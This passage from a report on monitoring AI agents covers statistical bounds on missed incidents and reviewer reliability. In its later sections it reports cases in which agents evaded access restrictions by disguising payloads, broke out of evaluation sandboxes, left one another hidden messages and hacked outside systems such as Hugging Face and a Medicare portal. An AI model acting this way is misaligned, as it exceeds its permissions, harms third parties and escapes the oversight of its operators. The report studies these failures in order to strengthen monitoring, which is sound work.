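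Even when every incident is visible to at least one detector, the estimate will be too low if both detectors tend to catch the same kinds of incident. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of a cancer registry that combines death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. Detectors that both favour long sessions have the same problem. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) shows that even slight dependence can cause a large error. In a simulation with three samples, being in the first sample raised the chance of being in the second from 50% to 60%. With a million draws, the method estimated that 4.6% of the population was in none of the samples, when the true figure was 12.5%.

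Detectors can also overlap less than chance would predict, which makes the estimate too high. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) notes this problem in official statistics. If A mainly catches bulk exports and B mainly catches emails, the overlap might be two incidents. The formula would then give an estimate of 60 incidents, even if there were only the 20 that the reviewers had seen.

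With more than two detectors, or several rounds of review, the firm can use Chao's estimator, which relies on how many incidents were found only once and how many were found twice. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses it to decide when people searching a document collection can stop reading. In the cautious version, they stop only when the 95% interval, as well as the estimate, meets the recall target. The method performed well in simulations, but it required changing how the search picked documents.

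If the reviewers confirm no incidents, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0 and gives no estimate. A common correction for small samples adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives an estimated total of 0. That 0 comes from the correction and is not evidence that the log contains no incidents.

### Reviewer error

All of these calculations treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct. If a reviewer recognises only a share s of the incidents they read, the rule of three becomes

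r ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With s at one half, the limit after 3,000 reviews doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, or 1,996 missed incidents.

Mistaking harmless sessions for incidents is just as damaging. If reviewers do this with one harmless session in 1,000, they will report about three incidents in the sample of 3,000 even if it contains none, and the firm will estimate that its detector missed 998 incidents. A second person should therefore check every session the first reviewer calls an incident.

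The firm can estimate s by having two people read the same flags independently. Suppose each marks 12 incidents, including nine that both mark. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 12 × 12 / 9 = 16 incidents, so each reviewer recognises about 75%. Together they found 15, or 94%. The estimate of 75% is too high if both reviewers miss some incidents for the same reason, such as a convincing excuse written by the agent. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) compares this method with one for factory inspectors that doesn't require knowing which defects both inspectors found, but does require data from several items. The firm can also estimate s by planting incidents.

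Reading every unflagged session twice would raise the upper limit on missed incidents. If one person reads each of 3,000 sessions and recognises 75% of the incidents, the limit is 1,331. With the same effort, two people could each read the same 1,500 sessions and together recognise 94% of the incidents, but the limit would rise to about 2,130. It is better for most sessions to have one reader and a random subset to have two. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) used this design to label failed computer-use sessions from three agents. A second annotator labelled 30% of the sessions, spread across the types of task, and a third settled disagreements.

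A simple agreement rate says little when incidents are rare. The two reviewers above disagree on only six of 2,000 flags, so they agree on 99.7%. But if each had marked 12 sessions and none were in common, they would still agree on 98.8%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 0.75 for the first pair and slightly below 0 for the second. The firm should also report the counts behind it, which here are nine sessions that both marked and six that only one marked.

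How well reviewers agree depends on the question. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, agreement on whether an agent had completed its task ranged from 89% to 99% (κ from 0.77 to 0.88). In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators looking for the step that caused a long run to fail chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. The closest evidence on incidents comes from *LPS-Bench* (2026), where two people judged whether agents had behaved safely and agreed on 210 of 216 sessions. They worked from written safety criteria for each case, which the firm's reviewers won't have for an incident that nobody predicted.

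Reviewers should not know a session's score or whether the detector flagged it. If they know a session is unflagged, they may read it less carefully and miss more incidents, which makes recall look higher than it is. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a blind check of a detector for cases in which an agent quietly replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one. Two annotators read 30 of the 1,020 flagged events and 30 of the 2,148 unflagged events, shuffled together with the flags hidden.

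That check also shows how much a few wrong verdicts can distort the estimate of missed events. One annotator judged that the detector had missed ten events. The definition excluded eight of these because the agent had repeated the tool call, and the other annotator had rejected all eight. Each unflagged event in the sample represented about 72 in the full set, so those eight verdicts amounted to about 570 supposed misses.

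Long sessions may be too hard to review without software. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) observes that a thorough review of one transcript "is often feasible only with AI assistance". But this assistance can bias the reviewer. In *LongRCA Bench*, a language model summarized what had happened but gave no opinion on the cause, and annotators had to support their verdicts with evidence from the original record.

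A model is a weaker substitute for a second human reader. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two researchers who labelled 185 agent sessions agreed with each other at κ = 0.75, while GPT-5.6-sol agreed with each of them at about κ = 0.63.

### Sessions that are not independent

Incidents often cluster, because one faulty task can produce many bad sessions and several agents can take part in the same leak. The limit of 998 still holds for the month's log despite this clustering if the firm drew each session at random from the full list, but not if it drew whole tasks to save reviewers from learning a new task for each session.

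Suppose the 3,000 sessions came from 100 randomly chosen tasks, with 30 sessions from each. If either all of a task's sessions are incidents or none are, the firm has only 100 independent observations, and the limit is 3/100 = 3%, or 29,940 sessions. For weaker clustering, an approximate correction is

effective sample = number read / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of sessions read per task and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a task. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 reviews are worth about 769, and the limit rises to about 3,900 missed incidents. With no incidents in the sample, the firm can't estimate ρ and has to assume a value.

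Clustering also affects predictions. If all 16 confirmed incidents came from one faulty job, this month's precision is still 0.8%, but next month's could be 0% once the firm fixes the job. An interval that treats the 16 as independent would be far too narrow. Capture-recapture has the same problem, since the six incidents that both detectors found could all belong to one easy-to-spot leak.

When a reviewer confirms an incident, they should open the other sessions from the same task and from any agents that exchanged messages with the agent involved. This is a good way to find more incidents, but the firm has to record these sessions separately from the random sample. The reviewer chose them for their link to a known incident, so the sampling weights don't apply to them.

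### Turning reviews into a labelled set

After several months, the firm has thousands of verdicts that it can use to test new detectors. Network operators face the same task, and two Internet-Drafts describe how to organise it. An Internet-Draft is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but it is not itself a standard.

*An Experiment* (Riccobene, Graf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cycle of detecting anomalies, validating them and refining the detector. In the validation stage, a person or a program confirms or discards each suspected problem. A database called a label store keeps the verdict, and every later change creates a new version. Riccobene and colleagues allow changes because the understanding of a problem can develop as more people examine it.

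In Anjum's draft, the operator tests a change to a detector by running the old and new versions on the same stored data and comparing them on the same labels. If the labelled set has grown since the last test, the operator has to run the old version again. The test report should give the labelled set's size and date range. Anjum does not accept figures from live alarms alone as evidence that a detector is good enough, because those figures include only the misses that somebody happened to report.

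Replaying old data doesn't remove this problem if most labels came from the old detector's flags. Suppose a six-month log contains 120 incidents. The old detector caught 96, customers reported two more, and 22 remain unknown. A new detector catches 80 of the 96, the two that customers reported, and 20 of the unknown ones.

| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the 98 labelled incidents | 96 / 98 = 98% | 82 / 98 = 84% |
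| True recall | 96 / 120 = 80% | 102 / 120 = 85% |

Reviewers should read the sessions that only the new detector flags before the firm compares it with the old one. Otherwise, the firm could count those unread sessions as false alarms and reject the better detector. The label store should mark unread sessions as unread, not as harmless. It should also record whether each reviewed session came from a flag, the random sample, a complaint or a link to another incident. If a session came from a sample, the store should record its chance of selection.

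The share of anomalies in a test set also affects a detector's F1 score. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of records that are anomalies. Anjum reports that three of eight detectors in his earlier study had an F1 of 0.582, exactly what flagging everything would give, and an AUROC between 0.17 and 0.22. When he recalculated the best detector's F1 as if only 5% of the records were anomalies, it fell from 0.906 to 0.670. If the firm tests detectors on its 16 confirmed incidents and 16 harmless sessions, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67.

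If the firm also uses labels to train or adjust a detector, it should keep all sessions from one task, or from one group of cooperating agents, together in either the training set or the test set. Anjum requires the same for network data, because records from one run resemble each other and a random split therefore inflates the results.

Some verdicts will remain uncertain. *LongRCA Bench* excluded 60 of 1,200 reviewed sessions because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. Such exclusions are reasonable for a benchmark, but at the same rate the firm would drop 250 of its 5,000 reviewed sessions, which could include every incident. It should label these sessions "unresolved" and calculate its results twice, counting them as harmless and then as incidents. With one unresolved session among the 3,000 reviewed unflagged sessions, the limit on missed incidents is 998 if that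 session is counted as harmless and about 1,580 if it is counted as an incident.

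## What a monitoring record supports when no serious incident is found

Suppose the firm fixes the faults behind its confirmed incidents. In a later month, the reviewers read all 2,000 flagged sessions and 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones and confirm no incident. The firm can truthfully say it found no incidents, but it could say the same if nobody had read any sessions. It has to work out how often incidents could have happened without the reviewers confirming one.

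### The zero-count bound

Reviewers confirm an incident from a flag only if the session reached the detector, the detector flagged it, and the reviewer recognised it. For one kind of incident,

expected confirmed incidents = sessions × incident rate × coverage × recall × recognition

Coverage is the share of agent activity that reaches the log and the detector, and recognition is the share of flagged incidents that reviewers recognise. When the expected number is 3, the chance of confirming none is about 5%, as in the rule of three. The 95% upper limit on the incident rate is therefore

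upper limit = 3 / (sessions × coverage × recall × recognition)

The detector flagged 14 of the 20 planted emails to outside addresses, a recall of 70%. Suppose that all of the month's million sessions reached the detector and that reviewers recognise 90% of the incidents they read. The limit for such emails is

3 / (1,000,000 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 4.8 per million sessions

If the true rate were 4.8 per million, only about one month in 20 would end with no confirmed incident. The 70% recall is an estimate, with an interval of 48% to 85%. If recall is 48%, the upper bound on the rate rises to 6.9 per million. We can be at least 92.5% confident in that bound, because there is a 5% chance of being misled by the zero count and about a 2.5% chance that recall is below 48%. This calculation still treats the 90% figure for recognition as exact.

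If the firm has planted incidents and tracked how many were escalated, it can use that share in place of recall × recognition. In the earlier test with an AI judge between the detector and the reviewers, eight of the 20 planted emails were escalated, or 40%. With that share, the same clean month would give a limit of 7.5 per million, or about 14 using the lower end of the share's interval.

The bound applies to the rate at which the agents produce incidents, which the firm needs to predict later months. The firm can also work out how many such emails this month's log could contain. If it has a 63% chance of confirming each one, the chance of missing them all is 0.37³ = 5.1% if there are three and 1.9% if there are four. The log could therefore plausibly contain three unnoticed emails, but probably not four.

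If the reviewers recognise exports and deletions at least as well as emails, the limit of 4.8 also applies to all three planted kinds of incident combined, so the firm doesn't need to add up separate limits. The detector's recall was higher for exports and deletions than for emails, so the firm was more likely to find an incident of either kind.

The limit is higher when incidents come in groups. Suppose one faulty job produces ten leaking emails at a time and the monitoring catches either all ten or none. The limit of 4.8 per million then applies to the groups, so the limit on emails is 48 per million.

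More sessions lower the limit if the agents and the monitoring stay the same. Five months without a confirmed incident would bring it to 0.95 per million. The calculation still works after one confirmed incident, but the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, which raises the limit for a single month to 7.5 per million.

None of this applies to kinds of incident that nobody planted, such as opening customer files without permission. If the detector missed 20 of these, the 3,000 random reviews would have only about a 6% chance of including at least one. For these kinds, the firm has only the random-sample bound. If reviewers recognise 90% of the incidents they see, that bound is 3 / (3,000 × 0.9) = 0.11% of the unflagged sessions, or about 1,100 per million, which is more than 200 times the limit for emails. The 90% is a guess, because nobody has tested the reviewers on these kinds of incident.

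### Stating the claim

The firm should report the limit together with the conditions behind it. For the clean month, its statement could read:

> From 1 to 30 June, the firm's customer-service agents ran 1,000,000 sessions, all of which reached the detector. By 20 July, reviewers had read all 2,000 flagged sessions and found no email that sent a customer's details to an outside address. The detector flagged 14 of 20 planted emails of this kind, and we assume that reviewers recognise 90% of those they read. The 95% upper limit on the rate of such emails is 4.8 per million sessions, or 6.9 if the detector's recall is at the lower end of its interval. For kinds of incident that we did not plant, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions gives a limit of about 1,100 per million. This statement does not cover agents that staff run on their own computers.

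The review's end date matters because the firm may learn more later. The statement also shows how thoroughly the firm searched. A firm that reads fewer sessions finds fewer incidents, so its record can look better for that reason alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes the related point that legal duties to report serious incidents begin only once a company knows about them.

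The claim also needs a definition of "serious". If the firm counts only cases with proven harm to a customer, it would leave out an email that bounced, even though the agent did what the firm wanted to prevent.

### OpenAI's five months of internal monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from monitoring the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. The monitor is an AI judge built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, not an anomaly detector, but the zero-count bound works the same way for both.

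Taking "tens of millions" cautiously as 10 million sessions, the limit on the most serious kind of incident is

3 / (10,000,000 × share caught) = 0.3 per million / share caught

If the monitoring caught every such incident, the limit would be 0.3 per million. If it caught one in ten, the limit would be 3 per million, and if it caught one in 100, the limit would be 30 per million, or 300 incidents in the 10 million sessions. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many incidents the monitor misses in real traffic, so the published evidence does not show which figure is right.

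OpenAI offered two indications that the monitor works well. It had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, and its latest version scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code. OpenAI said that this test was easier for the monitor than real deployments in several respects. GovAI objects that the employees' reports prove little if staff notice only the obvious cases. If there were thirty reports and the monitor flagged them all, the lower limit on recall would be 89%, but only for the sort of misbehaviour that employees notice, and an agent that was scheming competently would try not to be noticed.

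A record with no top-severity alerts can still contain incidents in the wider sense of behaviour the operator would want to stop. Tarre describes an agent that was denied access to something and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such cases rarer but did not end them.

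The monitoring missed less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly in custom or local setups. That is a small gap if those sessions resemble the others, but 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000 sessions, and unusual setups may have unusual permissions. If a maintenance agent with administrator rights ran 1,000 sessions a month at the firm and none were logged, the firm's overall coverage would be 99.9% even though it had no coverage of its most dangerous agent.

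For this reason, GovAI asks companies to report coverage separately for each type of deployment. It also asks for stage-by-stage results on artificial attacks, which would supply recall × recognition for the whole process. GovAI says these figures are informative only if the artificial attacks resemble real ones. It concludes that outsiders can't judge how effective offline monitoring is overall at either OpenAI or Anthropic, and it knows of no other company that has published anything on the subject.

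### Incidents outside the monitored activity

Both companies later disclosed serious incidents. An incident disclosed later contradicts an earlier claim only if the claim covered that kind of incident and the activity and period in which it occurred, so an evaluator should check those first.

Anthropic's break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's monitoring work had concentrated on internal coding agents and had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. A low alert rate among its coding agents was therefore no evidence about these tests. The company has since extended the monitoring to most other internal use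 of its most advanced agents.

Even a search aimed at this kind of failure missed the January 2026 incident. Only in August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, did Anthropic notice that its first search had left out a set of transcripts. The bound couldn't have revealed this gap, because it assumes the coverage figure is correct. Anthropic could still find the incident seven months later because it had kept the transcripts.

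The later sweep of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents, so the lower limit for its recall is 51%. At that recall, the sweep would have about a 6% chance of missing all of them if there were four more incidents, and a 3% chance if there were five, so a few more could remain. Even this limit is optimistic, since Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the sweep and all four came from the same partner's tests. The result also covers only incidents with signs of internet access.

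Another gap at Anthropic, involving people rather than agents, shows how a missing log can look like a clean one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the case, drawing on the company's August risk report. For eleven months, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so no flag could reach a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access.

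Anthropic then had a model search everything that people had typed on those platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests, leaving 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of the 378 could still have been something worse than tests, although Anthropic had other reasons to think they were harmless.

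Anthropic's February risk report did not cover these platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere. Any operator could reasonably infer the same, because finding one unmonitored route by accident suggests that the list of routes was incomplete.

### Alerts that nobody escalated

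OpenAI's most serious incident was also outside the activity it had described in March. According to its technical report, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. The attack does not contradict the March statement, because that statement covered five months of staff coding sessions, and the attack happened later, during research evaluations run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

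In this case, however, OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on an internal server for software packages, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced it to the evaluation and the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
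- **5 July:** After the package server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

The agents found another way out the next day. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its own agents to the attack. According to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood in early July why the message board mattered.

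In the bound's terms, the tool's recall was adequate for the June scan, but recognition failed. A monthly record that counted only escalated incidents would have shown none for June, although the alert was correct. Anthropic describes a similar failure in its review of training environments, where people sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives and flawed environments stayed in use for longer. A firm that assumes 90% recognition should test that figure by planting incidents that look like routine technical problems, because those are easy to dismiss. It should also keep a list of alerts that reviewers judged real but harmless, since someone may later see a pattern in them.

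OpenAI afterwards reviewed millions of past training and evaluation runs. A review begun after the Hugging Face attack found another incident. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicines got past blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it accessed patient records.

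Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research team ran the agent and that the company learned of the access only in August. The agent was doing web research, so it appears to have been outside the coding deployments described in March, and June was also outside the period covered. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's systems had not detected the access either. OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after the event. A report on June written in July would therefore have missed the incident, even if it had included the absence of outside complaints as evidence.

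CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also planned to extend its monitoring of models' reasoning and to alert staff within 30 minutes. Wider monitoring improves coverage only from the day it starts. To cover earlier periods, a company has to search its old logs again, which is possible only if it kept them. It should run such a search whenever it learns of a new kind of incident, and correct its past statements if necessary.

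### What voids the claim

The bound assumes that the incident rate, coverage, recall and recognition stayed the same throughout the period. Evidence from both companies suggests that the incident rate can change a great deal.

A new model can behave very differently from the one before. Anthropic recreated elements of the break-ins as a simulated test, in which Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The firm can't assume that the next change will also be an improvement.

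An agent's incident rate also depends on its instructions and surrounding software. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack out-of-scope infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products. If the firm removed similar instructions from its agent and the effect were as large, a rate of 4 incidents per million could rise to 400 per million.

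The mix of tasks can have nearly as large an effect. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A firm that starts giving its agents tasks they can't complete may see a sharp rise in incidents, even if neither the model nor the tools have changed.

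The table lists changes that should trigger a fresh evaluation.

| Change | What it can invalidate | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | Incident rate, recall | Start a new count of sessions and plant incidents produced with the new agent |
| New tool or permission | List of incident kinds | Work out what harm the tool makes possible, and plant it |
| New type of task or customer | Incident rate, comparison group | Report these sessions separately until there are enough for their own bound |
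| New log format or missing field | Coverage, recall | Run live planted incidents, and leave the affected days out of the claim |
| Refitted detector or new threshold | Recall | Test again with planted sessions that nobody used to make the change |
| New reviewers or review instructions | Recognition | Plant incidents among the flags without telling the reviewers |
| Incident found by another route | Potentially any part of the claim | Find out whether logging, detection or review failed |

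The firm won't always know about a change. A supplier may update its model without notice, or a team may start an agent without connecting it to the log. To find unlogged activity, the firm can compare the number of model calls in its log with the number on the supplier's bill each month. If the bill lists 5% more calls, some agent activity is probably missing from the log.

OpenAI's report warns that security gaps often arise by accident, from human error or several small changes that seem unrelated. It recommends using AI agents to continuously attack a company's own systems to check that the protections still work. The firm can apply the same idea to monitoring by planting a few new incidents every month.

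Suppose the firm plants ten emails a month. If recall is still 70%, the detector will flag four or fewer of them in only about 5% of months, so the firm could start a full evaluation whenever that happens. If recall has fallen to 20%, the detector will flag four or fewer in 97% of months, and the firm will almost certainly notice. But if recall has fallen to 50%, the detector will flag four or fewer in only 38% of months, so the decline could go unnoticed for some time. Adding up several months' results makes a moderate decline easier to see.

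An incident that comes to light through a customer or another company is also a test of the monitoring. One missed email doesn't contradict the firm's estimates, since it expects to miss 37% of them. If customers report four separate leaks, the chance that the monitoring missed all four is only 1.9% under those estimates. But customers may mostly notice the leaks that the monitoring missed, because the firm stops the others early. The firm should therefore count every known leak from the period before it lowers its recall estimate, and it should withdraw the figure of 4.8 per million until it has done so.
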